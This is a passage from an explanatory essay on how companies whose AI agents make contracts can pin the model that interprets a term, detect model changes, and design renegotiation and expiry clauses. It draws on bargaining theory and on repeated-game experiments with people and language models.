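Paying per request for the provider's dated version is the cheapest arrangement. The provider bears the storage cost, and the parties accept the risks above. Some providers sell extended access. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown in some cases, and Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* lets customers move a retiring model to a reserved service during a three-month notice period and keep using it. This suits a company with steady traffic better than two companies that want a verdict twice a year, because customers normally pay for reserved capacity even when it is idle. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again, but the parties can't use them to settle a dispute until it does.

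Under the second arrangement, a neutral third party holds the weights and runs the model on request, much as escrow companies hold source code for software customers. Commercial providers have an obvious reason not to hand over their weights, so in practice this works mainly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. When Together AI withdrew one such model, DeepSeek-V3.1, Facchini lost access to it through that service, but anyone with a copy could still run it. Facchini therefore limits the theory of expiring evidence to models that a provider controls. A company that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model decides when that copy changes.

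Storing a model costs much less than running it. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the bill is about $13 a month. If running the model takes a server with eight accelerators (specialised AI chips) that each rent for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A custodian that starts the model only when a dispute arises could probably judge all 400 records in an hour or two. The custodian also has to preserve the software that turns text into model inputs and carries out the calculations, and keep it working on hardware available years later.

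Each party can also keep its own copy of the weights. This doubles the storage cost, but neither party depends on anyone else staying in business. Both can run the disputed case and compare the answers, so neither has to trust the other's report. But nothing limits how often A's new agent can search the snapshot for mistakes to exploit. A custodian could log or limit these queries, which is a good reason to pay for one when the parties don't trust each other.

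### Proving which model gave the verdict

If A reports that the snapshot approved all 10,000 records, B needs a way to check that A used the model they named. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. When the parties sign the contract, they can include the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the settings. Anyone with a copy of these files can later check it against the hashes with very little computation.

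A matching hash proves that a file is the right one, but not that it produced a particular verdict. Checking the hash also requires access to the file. Customers of a commercial provider see only a model name in each response, and that name may stay the same when the model changes. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October, although its behaviour differed between the two months.

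Attested hardware closes part of this gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and use a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which software and data they loaded. B could then check that A's verdict came from the agreed weights. A provider could offer this check without revealing its weights, because customers would see only the hash. If OpenAI had published such statements in both years, Facchini would have known whether the weights behind GPT-4.1 had changed. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the protected area.

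A cryptographic proof removes that dependence on hardware. Whoever runs the model proves mathematically that these weights and this input give this output, and others can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes it unattractive for thousands of small deals. Many such systems also replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the model covered by the proof may differ slightly from the one the parties tested.

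A simpler check would probably be enough for most agreements. Before signing, A and B run the snapshot on a set of secret test cases and store the verdicts. They later mix some of these cases into ordinary requests. If someone has substituted a model that disagrees with the snapshot on 5% of such cases, 59 of them have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. The method works with any of the three arrangements, including a provider's dated version. It shows only that something has changed, not what or why, but that is enough to trigger a fallback rule.

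### Why the same weights can give different verdicts

Even an honest custodian with the right file may not be able to reproduce an old verdict exactly. The parties can remove deliberate randomness by fixing the settings, where the interface still lets them, but rounding errors remain, and these can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

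A language model performs billions of such additions with more digits. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The effect is usually tiny, but it matters when two possible next words have almost the same score, because the model may then pick a different one and continue from there. The model's answer may therefore vary between runs in borderline cases, though it tends to stay the same in clear ones.

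A custodian, or parties who hold the weights, can reduce this problem by processing one request at a time on the same type of hardware, with software that fixes the order of the additions. Customers of a shared service usually can't do this, so they have to rely on the majority result of repeated runs and should treat a nearly even split as no verdict. Facchini notes that OpenAI acknowledges changing its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter a model's output.

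Earlier conversation can also change how a model behaves. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real sessions in which AI agents had written software for hours, and asked the model short, unrelated questions at different points. They put each question to a copy of the session so it couldn't affect what came later. For comparison, they also questioned the models after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked about their own coding habits and preferences, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the standard assistant after the real session than after the filler, by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

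Ding and colleagues often found the change at the earliest point they measured, and it didn't steadily grow. Some models also gave longer answers and followed simple format instructions less reliably, such as a request for only a single command. Inserting one reminder of the assistant's role mostly restored the usual style. The experiment didn't measure whether a model sorts cases differently, so it doesn't show that a long session would change a verdict on "anonymised". It does give A and B a reason to start every dispute in a fresh session containing only the agreed prompt and evidence, which has no drawback for them.

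Filters are harder to control because they belong to the provider. Facchini found that even Anthropic, which made the strongest promise about fixed versions, excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from it. A new filter might block the question about the 400 records, since it is about whether someone could identify patients from their data. The contract should treat a refusal as no verdict, so that neither A nor B can claim it shows the records passed or failed.

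### What agent protocols fix

Companies' agents increasingly communicate through shared protocols, which could in principle be used to name an agreement's interpreter and define its terms. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, defines the format for messages and tasks and has each agent publish a description of itself, with an address, a version number and a list of skills. The version number refers to the agent, so its owner can replace the underlying model without changing the number. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced later that year, adds signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, with expiry times. In Agora, a research design from 2024, agents write their own protocols in plain text and identify each document by its hash, which ensures that both agents are using the same wording.

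These designs establish who sent a message, which text the parties approved and, in some cases, how long the approval lasts, but not which cases a word covers. A signature can prove that B ordered 10,000 "anonymised" records, and both agents can hold the same document with the same hash, yet they can still disagree about whether 400 of those records count as anonymised.

Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to keeping meaning fixed in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF hasn't endorsed the draft, which expires on 7 January 2027 unless it is updated. It concerns software that manages telecommunications networks, where two systems may describe the same equipment in incompatible formats. For example, one standard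 represents an optical network as a single structure with several layers, while another uses a separate network for each layer.

Under the draft, each agent first states the categories implied by its data format. The two agents then discuss the differences in ordinary language, using examples, counter-examples and reference documents, and ask a human expert when they get stuck. They use the agreed correspondences to generate a translator, ordinary code that converts one side's data into the other's format. They test it by translating data across and back, and start using it if the result matches the original. The agents use language models during the discussion, but later messages don't need them.

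The translator has advantages over a pinned language model because it is a small program that both companies can store, hash and run for years. It gives the same output every time, and no provider can retire it. But a wrong translator can pass the test. If it turns A's "delivered" into B's "dispatched" and back again, every record will return intact and the two companies will still disagree about who owes what. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a correspondence can preserve form and still be wrong in use, and they want agents to check the translator in the setting where it will run.

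Janz and colleagues also consider what an agent should do when it receives a concept it doesn't have. It can reject the concept, apply a preset rule, ask a human, or extend its own categories and record the change. They prefer the last option when the other side's description is good enough. If no description can bridge the gap, they require the agent to report it rather than invent a match. A could extend its categories to include "cannot be identified", so that both agents could mark the same 400 records. It would still need a separate rule to decide whether those records satisfy the promise it made before it had the concept.

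The draft gives three sketches of how the method might work but no test results. The method works best for data with defined fields. A translator can convert a date or a stock count by rule, but it can't judge whether someone could recognise a patient from an occupation and an operation date unless the parties first reduce that judgement to a rule.

Janz and colleagues want agents to reopen the discussion when either side's data format changes, or when the translator receives data that it can't handle cleanly. B's update would have met neither condition, because B's records arrived in the same fields as before and the translator would have passed all 10,000 without an error.

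## Renegotiating after a major update

A re-ratification clause for A and B needs a trigger that covers updates like B's, which left the data format unchanged. The clause must also specify who reports the event, which terms it reopens, how long the talks may last and which rule applies if they fail.

### What the clause has to settle

A clause for A and B might read like this:

> Each company gives ten days' notice before it changes the model, prompt or tools of the agent that carries out this agreement. Both agents then judge a fresh random sample of records. If a term fails the test, the companies reopen only that term and the price of the records it affects. They have 15 days to agree. During the talks, and if the talks fail, the reading of that term at signing applies to records already delivered. Neither company has to make or accept new orders that depend on the term.

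The company that updates its agent must report the change, because it usually learns of it first. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) mentions an older convention that a software agent that can't keep a commitment must tell the agents that depend on it. The clause above requires notice earlier, before anyone knows whether the update affects a commitment. Ten days gives the companies time to run the old and new agents on the same records. A company can't report a change that its provider never announced, so the agents should also retest at set intervals.

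If A ships a batch while B's notice is on its way, the companies need to know which reading applies to that batch. A simple test is to use the reading in force on the date A accepted the order, since both companies have a record of that date.

The time limit matters because the fallback rule gives the side it favours a reason to stall. Two agents can exchange a thousand offers in an afternoon, but somebody at each company may have to approve the result, so 15 days is more realistic than an hour.

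A fallback rule doesn't have to stop the whole agreement. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that has to visit three rooms, one of which turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure. The software blocks that visit and lets the other two go ahead. A and B could likewise set aside the disputed records and continue with the rest.

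### Which event should reopen the deal

| Trigger | What it misses | When it fires needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| New version number | Changes made under the old name; new prompts and tools | At every release that leaves the term alone |
| Changed weights | New prompts, tools, filters and data sources | After any retraining, however minor |
| Failed retest | Changes too rare for the sample to show; changes that both agents share | At a rate the parties can choose |
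| A party's own declaration | Changes that the party prefers to hide | Whenever reopening would pay |

A change in version number is the easiest trigger for renegotiation to check, but probably the worst one to rely on. It can miss changes in behavior, as when GPT-4.1 kept its name for a year while its answers in Facchini's test changed. It also reopens agreements far too often. If both sides of an agreement update four times a year, they would have to renegotiate it eight times, and a company with 500 such agreements would face 4,000 renegotiations a year.

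A hash of the weights can reveal that a model has changed even if its name hasn't, provided the party can get the hash from whoever runs the model. It doesn't detect changes to the system prompt, such as a new instruction to treat doubtful records as defective.

A declaration is the only trigger in the table that can respond directly to events outside both agents. Suppose a hospital publishes a list of operation dates that lets anyone trace some of the records. Neither agent has changed, but B can report the problem, though it could also report one whenever it wants a discount. Durfee and Singh point out that an agent could make a commitment worthless by promising to act only if no better goal comes along. A free right to reopen the agreement comes close to that.

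One remedy is to charge a fee for reopening a term. Durfee and Singh describe a scheme by Sandholm and Lesser in which an agent may back out of a commitment if it pays a penalty set in advance. A and B could charge $200 to whichever company reopens a term by declaration. At $2 a record, B would then reopen the deal over 400 records ($800) but not over 40 ($80). A still can't tell from the fee how likely B is to pay it, a weakness Durfee and Singh also see in the original scheme.

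The triggers work better in sequence. A new version, changed weights or a new prompt should lead only to a retest, which takes little work. The companies should renegotiate a term only if it fails the retest or one of them pays to reopen it.

### How regulators define a major change

Regulators have to decide which changes to an approved AI system require a new assessment, so their rules are useful examples for A and B when drafting their agreement. But the rules cover what companies owe the public, not what they owe each other.

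The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 43* page, which predates amendments from 2026, such a change requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider specified them in advance.

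This definition is based on a change's effect, so a new version number alone doesn't trigger a new assessment. That avoids many needless assessments but leaves hard cases. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses several involving a retailer's hiring software. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications and slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It might change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, which alters neither code nor training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. In CERRE's view, whether these changes count depends partly on how broadly the provider described its plans in the first assessment.

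B can exploit this by listing "any improvement to the model" as a planned change, so that no update ever reopens the deal. A should accept only planned changes that come with a test and a limit on how much verdicts may change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future updates when they first apply for approval. The final guidance on these optional plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to FDA slides, a plan should describe the modifications, how the maker will carry them out and check them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

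A and B could attach a similar plan to their contract. For example, B might expect to move to a new release every quarter and agree to test 300 records each time. If the verdicts stay within the limit, the agreement continues without renegotiation.

But a planned change to one system can still cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first vendor releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes the scores for elderly patients more accurate. The alarm system may now perform worse because its developer validated it against the old scores, even though neither product has had a substantial modification. A and B therefore have reason to test how an update to one agent affects the other's results, even when the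 updated agent has improved.

CERRE also sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding tools and prompts, the safeguards, or the human oversight. These four categories make a good checklist for the notice clause, which omits safeguards and oversight in the draft above.

CERRE notes that under the EU's product rules, a maker whose modified product needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. The draft clause similarly limits renegotiation to one term and its price.

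### Where to set the alarm

Suppose noise alone makes the two agents contradict each other on 2% of records. The companies retest a term on 100 random records and reopen it if they find five or more contradictions. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(100, i) · 0.02ⁱ · 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 4,

where X is the number of contradictions. This comes to 5.1%. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a 56% chance of an alarm, so the test misses the change almost half the time.

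The chance of a false alarm grows with each retest. If the companies retest one term every month at a 5% false alarm rate, and the results are independent, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A larger sample helps. With 300 records and an alarm at 11 contradictions, false alarms fall to 4.1% and the test catches a rise to 5% in 89% of cases. The companies can save work by using the larger sample only when the smaller one has raised an alarm, and reopening the term only if both do:

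| Rule | False alarm, one retest | False alarm, 12 monthly retests | Catches a rise to 5%, one retest | Catches it within three retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records, alarm at 5 | 5.1% | 47% | 56% | 92% |
| The same, then 300 more, alarm at 11 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 50% | 88% |

The two-step rule seems clearly better for an agreement that runs for months. It is slightly slower but prevents nearly all the pointless renegotiations. For a single large delivery, where there may be no second retest, the companies should use the larger sample from the start.

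The alarm's threshold also has to suit the normal level of noise. At the 4% disagreement rate that followed B's update, the alarm set at five contradictions in 100 would sound only 37% of the time. But A and B normally had no noise, so they could set the threshold at one contradiction in 100, and the alarm would sound 98% of the time.

### Who gains from reopening

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, summarise the standard theory. The parties can't foresee the future well enough to write everything down, so they fill the gaps later by renegotiating. If both know the relevant facts and neither is short of money, they will settle on whatever creates the most value. But each must then share the return on its earlier investment with the other. Both expect this, so they invest too little.

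The fallback rule determines how much each has to share. Call what A and B would get if talks failed d_A and d_B, and the total they can share if they agree V. If they split the gain from agreeing equally, A gets

d_A + ½(V − d_A − d_B).

A rule that moves a dollar from B to A if talks fail therefore also moves a dollar from B to A if they succeed, so the rule affects the outcome even if nobody ever uses it.

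Suppose B has agreed to pay $20,000 for the 10,000 records, which are worth $30,000 to it. A has spent $12,000 preparing them to B's specification, and other buyers would pay only $2,000 for the lot. Just before delivery, B updates and objects to records priced at $800. If the clause reopens the whole agreement and ends it when talks fail, d_A is $2,000, and d_B is zero, assuming B has no other supplier. Leaving aside the small loss on the disputed records, A gets $16,000 instead of $20,000, so half its $8,000 profit goes to B.

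This is hold-up, and it can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the preparation had cost $17,000, A would have made $3,000 under the original contract but would lose $1,000 if the contract were reopened this way. Expecting this, A would refuse the deal, ask for payment in advance, or prepare the records less carefully. Limiting the talks to the disputed records removes most of the danger, because B then has little to gain from timing an update to suit itself.

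A can hold up B in the same way. If B has built a product around A's data and can't quickly replace that data, a clause that ends the supply when talks fail would let A update and demand a higher price.

### The 400 records under two fallback rules

Now suppose that A has delivered the records and B hasn't paid. The 400 disputed records cost $800. B has decided to delete them unless someone makes them safe, so they are worth nothing to B as they are. A can blur the dates and occupations for $200, which would make them worth $1,200 to B. The repair therefore creates a net gain of $1,000, which the companies split equally.

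| | Reading at signing applies | Updated reading applies |
|---|---|---|
| If talks fail, A gets | $800 | $0 |
| If talks fail, B gets | −$800 | $0 |
| B pays for the records and the repair | $1,500 | $700 |
| A's result after repair | $1,300 | $500 |
| B's result after repair | −$300 | $500 |

The companies repair the records under either fallback rule. The rule determines only who pays, and the difference is the $800 price of the records.

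In practice the talks are harder, because A knows more about the cost of the repair and B knows more about the value of the records. Each has a reason to exaggerate, so the repair may not happen, in which case the fallback result applies in full.

Each rule also changes what the companies do beforehand. If B's updated reading applies, B can get free repairs or a refund by buying a better model between delivery and payment, so A would probably raise its prices. If the reading at signing applies, A bears no risk from later models and has little reason to remove more than that reading requires.

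A third option is to apply whichever reading is worse for the company that updated. That removes the profit from a well-timed update, but it gives both companies a reason to hide updates or delay useful ones. The draft clause instead uses the old reading for delivered records and leaves new orders open. A can still rely on the price of finished work, and B doesn't have to keep buying records it can no longer use.

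### Planning for what nobody can describe

The theory usually assumes the parties know what might happen but can't prove to a court what happened. In the model by Hart and John Moore that Fehr and colleagues tested, both sides know the seller's costs may be high or low, and both see which occurs. A and B face a harder problem because neither had drawn the distinction behind their dispute when they signed, so they couldn't have written a rule for it.

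The two companies could still have foreseen that some of the records might turn out to be worthless. A clause can divide such losses by size without naming a cause. For instance, A might bear the first $500 of any loss from a defect that neither side knew about at signing, and the companies would share the rest. Such a clause survives an ontology change better than a list of defects does. However, the losses are hard to verify, because B reports its own and has a reason to inflate them.

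An informal promise to adjust the price if circumstances change is weaker. Fehr and colleagues report Hart and Moore's view that when the two sides have slightly different information, each may convince itself that the circumstances favour it.

### Promising conduct or promising a result

A could also promise something that depends less on what later models discover. Durfee and Singh argue that an agent should commit to its own actions, since those are what it controls. Under their definition, an agent keeps a commitment if it follows a plan that, judged when it made the promise, had at least the promised probability of achieving the result, even if bad luck then prevents that result.

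Their example is a robot that can open a gate for a person by flicking a switch. The switch works 70% of the time, and a crowd may gather that makes the trip less worthwhile for the robot. As the robot learns more about the crowd, it may change its plan, but only to one that is consistent with what it has already done and that would have met the promised probability if chosen at the start. It can't drop the promise just because the trip has become unattractive.

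In a simpler version, the switch always works and a crowd gathers half the time. A robot that promised to open the gate for certain has to go through the crowd and lose 5.01 points, although turning away would lose it only 0.81. A robot that plans for both outcomes can instead promise a 50% chance of opening the gate, and go to the switch only if no crowd gathers. The person then knows in advance how much to rely on the robot.

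This works because learning about the crowd changes how much the robot wants to go, not whether its plan will succeed. The robot can always keep its promise by ignoring what it has learned. But if it learns more about how the world works, it may discover that its plan was never likely to succeed. If it may then switch to any plan it likes, the promise means little. Yet the person can't insist on a plan that reaches the promised probability, because there may be none left. Durfee and Singh leave this problem open.

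B's discovery belongs to that open case, because it showed that a capable model can identify people even after their names are removed. A promise about conduct would at least have settled who bears the loss. For example, A could promise to remove ten listed fields, run a named re-identification program on every record, and withhold any record the program can trace to a person. Once A has done this, it has kept its promise, and B bears the risk of what later models can find. If A instead promises that nobody will ever identify the people, A bears that risk and would presumably charge more.

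Conduct terms should need reopening less often, since a log can show whether A removed a field. But they can become useless even if A follows them, for example if every new model can trace records that the named program passes. So B should keep the right to reopen them for future orders.

### What people do when a contract leaves the price open

The bargaining theory assumes that people perform equally well whatever terms they end up with. Hart and Moore doubt this and suggest that a contract sets what each side feels entitled to. People don't resent missing out on something the contract never offered, but if it allowed a range of outcomes and they get a poor one, they may do the job badly on purpose.

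Fehr and colleagues tested the idea with 328 students in Zurich, who earned money according to their results. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer offered either a rigid contract with one price or a flexible contract with a range of prices, and two sellers competed for it in an auction. The seller's costs then turned out, at random, to be low (80% of the time) or high. Under a flexible contract, the buyer then chose a price from the range. Under a rigid contract, the two could trade only if costs were low. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and made the product worth 40 points less to the buyer, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

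When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of rigid contracts and 75% of flexible ones, although buyers paid more under the flexible contracts (51.1 points on average, against 40.7). Buyers earned 77.9 points with a rigid contract and 68.9 with a flexible one. If everyone had cared only about money, buyers would have earned more with the flexible contract (about 93 points, against 86).

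Sellers, however, earned less under rigid contracts, 18.1 points compared with 27.2 under flexible ones. Buyers and sellers together earned almost the same under both, 96.0 points and 96.1. Flexible contracts allowed trade when costs were high, but lower quality offset the gain. Fehr and colleagues stress that the result depends on the numbers they chose, and that flexible contracts would do better if high costs were more common.

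Sellers delivered low quality less often when the highest price in the flexible range was cut from 140 to 95. A re-ratification clause can similarly cap how far the price may move, for instance at 10% either way.

In another variant, where a random draw set the terms instead of an auction, sellers delivered low quality significantly more often even under rigid contracts. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder likewise conclude in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* that a contract doesn't work as a reference point unless competition set its terms. After an update, A and B bargain only with each other, so the new terms may produce less goodwill than the original ones did. Asking a few rival suppliers for quotes before the talks might restore some of that goodwill, and would show both sides what the records now sell for.

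The experiment didn't test renegotiation directly, because its buyers picked a price from a range the contract already allowed and nobody reopened an agreed term. It also involved people, and an AI agent may have no feelings of entitlement. But the staff who supervise the agent do, and they can tell it to do no more than the contract requires.

The language-model experiments on promises described earlier tested what a model says or does about a promise within a conversation, so they don't show whether its successor would keep that promise. The simulation by Schoenegger and colleagues changed one agent's reading partway through, but the agents settled the difference with the entrenchment rule and had no price to bargain over. A more direct experiment would let two agents sign a contract and start work on it, then replace the model behind one of them. Researchers could vary the fallback rule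 and measure how much of the other side's investment the updated agent captures, and whether the quality of the work drops afterwards.

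## Letting the agreement expire

A re-ratification clause works only if somebody notices a change, whereas a sunset clause takes effect on its date whether or not anyone does. If A and B's agreement ends on 30 June, a change in how B applies "anonymised" can't affect deliveries after that date, even if neither company notices it. But if they sign the same words again without checking them, the changed meaning will bind them for another term.

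### What ends and what replaces it

The simplest clause ends the whole agreement. This gives the most protection, but the companies also lose the price and delivery schedule, which may be working well.

They can instead let individual terms expire. The definition of "anonymised" might lapse every month while the price and schedule run for a year. Terms whose meaning is likely to change would expire sooner, and a more stable term such as "delivered" could last as long as the agreement. Orders that arrive after a definition has lapsed can follow the rule for disputed terms in the draft re-ratification clause.

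Renewing the agreement automatically unless a party objects takes the least work, but it gives up most of the protection. A company objects only to a change it has noticed, so the clause works much like a trigger. A better version renews a term automatically only if the term passes a fresh test. The agreement can also expire when a condition is met. For instance, if the companies have named a provider's model as interpreter, they could end the agreement when the provider retires that model.

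Expiry helps more with a continuing supply than with a single delivery. In the original example, A delivered all 10,000 records at once, so a shorter term wouldn't have reduced the number in dispute.

### How long a term should last

A simple model with invented figures shows what the agreement's best length depends on. Suppose A now sends B 500 records a day at $2 each. After an update changes B's reading of "anonymised", B can't use 4% of them, which costs $40 a day until the next renewal. Call this daily loss L. Such changes happen at random, at an average rate of r a day, and each renewal costs c, including the test and any staff time.

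If the term lasts T days, a change will on average come halfway through it and cause T/2 days of losses. The expected loss is therefore rLT/2 a day. Renewals add c/T a day, so the total is

rLT/2 + c/T.

A longer term raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(rL)).

With c = $200, L = $40 and one change every 90 days, the best term is 30 days, and the total cost is $13.33 a day.

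The formula counts the losses from two changes in the same term separately. If a second change does no further damage, the best term is 34 days. This is close to the formula's answer because a second change within a month is unlikely, but the formula becomes unreliable when the term is about as long as the usual gap between changes.

The companies will know r only roughly, but choosing the wrong term isn't very costly. A term of either 15 or 60 days costs $16.67 a day, 25% more than the best term.

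If faster model releases bring more frequent changes, the best term gets shorter:

| Average time between changes | Best term | Renewals a year | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 42 days | 9 | $9.43 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 12 | $13.33 |
| 45 days | 21 days | 17 | $18.86 |
| 30 days | 17 days | 21 | $23.09 |

If changes come four times as often, the agreement's duration only halves. Only updates that alter the meaning of the concept in the agreement count as changes. The companies can estimate r by counting how many past updates changed verdicts on that concept.

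So far the model assumes every renewal catches the change. If a renewal catches it with probability q, the change goes undetected for an average of T(1/q − ½) days instead of T/2. At q = 50%, the cost of a 30-day term doubles to $26.67 a day. The cheapest term falls to 17 days, which still costs $23.09 a day. A 50% detection rate is realistic, since the 100-record retest described earlier does only slightly better.

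With a 30-day term, raising q from 50% to 100% would save $400 per renewal, twice what the renewal costs. Money is therefore better spent here on improving the tests than on renewing more often. If q is zero, perhaps because both agents have changed in the same way and the test only compares them with each other, renewals add costs without preventing anything.

### What short terms cost

A company invests less in a relationship that may end soon. Suppose A could spend $3,000 on software that cuts its cleaning costs by $50 a day. The software pays for itself after 60 days, but A can count on only 30. If the companies renew with probability p each time, the relationship lasts 30/(1 − p) days on average, so A breaks even on average only if p is at least 1/2. B can also use the renewal for hold-up, as it could with a trigger.

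Letting only the definition expire removes some of this risk, because A still has a buyer for records that both agents agree on. B could also promise to repay part of A's unrecovered investment if B doesn't renew. This would make leaving more expensive for B, so the companies should limit the payment to spending that B approved in advance.

Repeated bargaining is another cost. If each renewal costs $200, 500 agreements on 30-day terms would cost about $1.2 million a year to renew, so here too staff should deal only with terms that fail the test.

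### Why a known end invites cheating

A known end date also weakens each side's reason to behave well. Dal Bó (2005) studied this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore earned a player more points in any single round, whatever the other player did.

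In the last round, nobody can punish a defection later, so players who care only about points both defect. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. A might defect by skipping a costly identification check on the final batch, and B might defect by refusing to pay the final invoice.

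An uncertain end date breaks the argument because no round is certain to be the last. Let δ be the probability of another round, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Continued cooperation earns 65/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 100 points once and 35 in each later round, or 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) ≈ 0.54.

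A and B could use a public source of random numbers to decide each day whether the agreement continues. But undetected changes would then cost more, because when the chance of ending is the same every day, a change lasts for one mean term on average, compared with half a term when the term is fixed. In the example, the best average term falls from 30 days to 21, and the cost rises from $13.33 to $18.86 a day.

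A cheaper compromise is to draw the end date at random from a window, such as day 20 to day 40. This costs only about 27 cents a day more than a fixed 30-day term. The window has a last possible day, so backward induction still applies in theory. Whether that matters in practice depends on how far ahead the agents reason.

Likely renewal has a similar effect to a random end. If A and B usually renew, day 30 probably isn't the last round, and each has a reason to protect the next term. The end becomes certain once one of them gives notice that it won't renew. A long notice period gives the other time to find a new partner, but it also lengthens the period in which neither expects another term.

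### What people do near the end

Dal Bó tested the argument on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned money for their points. Some students played games with a fixed number of rounds. The others played games in which a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. Dal Bó chose the fixed lengths to match the average lengths of the random games. The table shows how often players cooperated. It leaves out the first three games under each rule, when most of the learning took place.

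| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four rounds expected | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Fixed at four rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Random, two rounds expected | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Fixed at two rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | – | – |

When the expected length was the same, players cooperated less under a fixed ending than under a random one, starting in the first round. In the last of four fixed rounds, they cooperated about as rarely as people who played a single round (10.3%). Misunderstanding the die probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Dal Bó asked people how long a random game would last, 92.7% gave the correct number or a lower one.

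The size of the rewards mattered too. In a second version of the game, players earned 75 points each for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, which lowers the required δ to about 0.45. When the chance of another round was one half, players could therefore sustain cooperation in this version but not in the first. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds in the second version and 3.2% in the first.

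In games with a fixed length of four rounds, cooperation fell as players gained experience, from 31.6% in the first game to 20.8% in the tenth. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a later experiment in which each person played between 23 and 77 games with random endings, found that cooperation also fell to low levels when the rewards and the chance of continuing couldn't sustain it. Cooperation between companies' agents may fall quickly if the agents complete thousands of deals and learn from past ones.

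These results favour an uncertain end, though not overwhelmingly. Even in the games with a random ending and an expected length of four rounds, players defected 62% of the time. Dal Bó also notes that in earlier experiments with ten fixed rounds, people cooperated a lot at first and less towards the end. A known end date therefore doesn't ruin an agreement from the start, but the last deliveries need extra protection.

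### What language models do near the end

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated the first version of this experiment with six language models. On average, the models cooperated in 37.8% of choices when the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing, and in 24.0% when they knew it had four rounds. The human figures were 37.6% and 21.4%.

Two models account for the gap in cooperation between random and fixed endings, although the averages look much like human ones. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 98.7% of choices with a random ending and 30.5% with a fixed one, and Claude 3.7 in 65.9% and 40.6%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less with a random ending than with a fixed one, and the other two models hardly cooperated at all.

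Zheng and colleagues also found that the wording could have produced the difference. Cooperation averaged 33.3% when they told the models that the game would continue with probability zero, and 16.2% when they said that there would be one round, which is the same game. Raising the chance of continuing from one half to three quarters made almost no difference.

Newer models vary even more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

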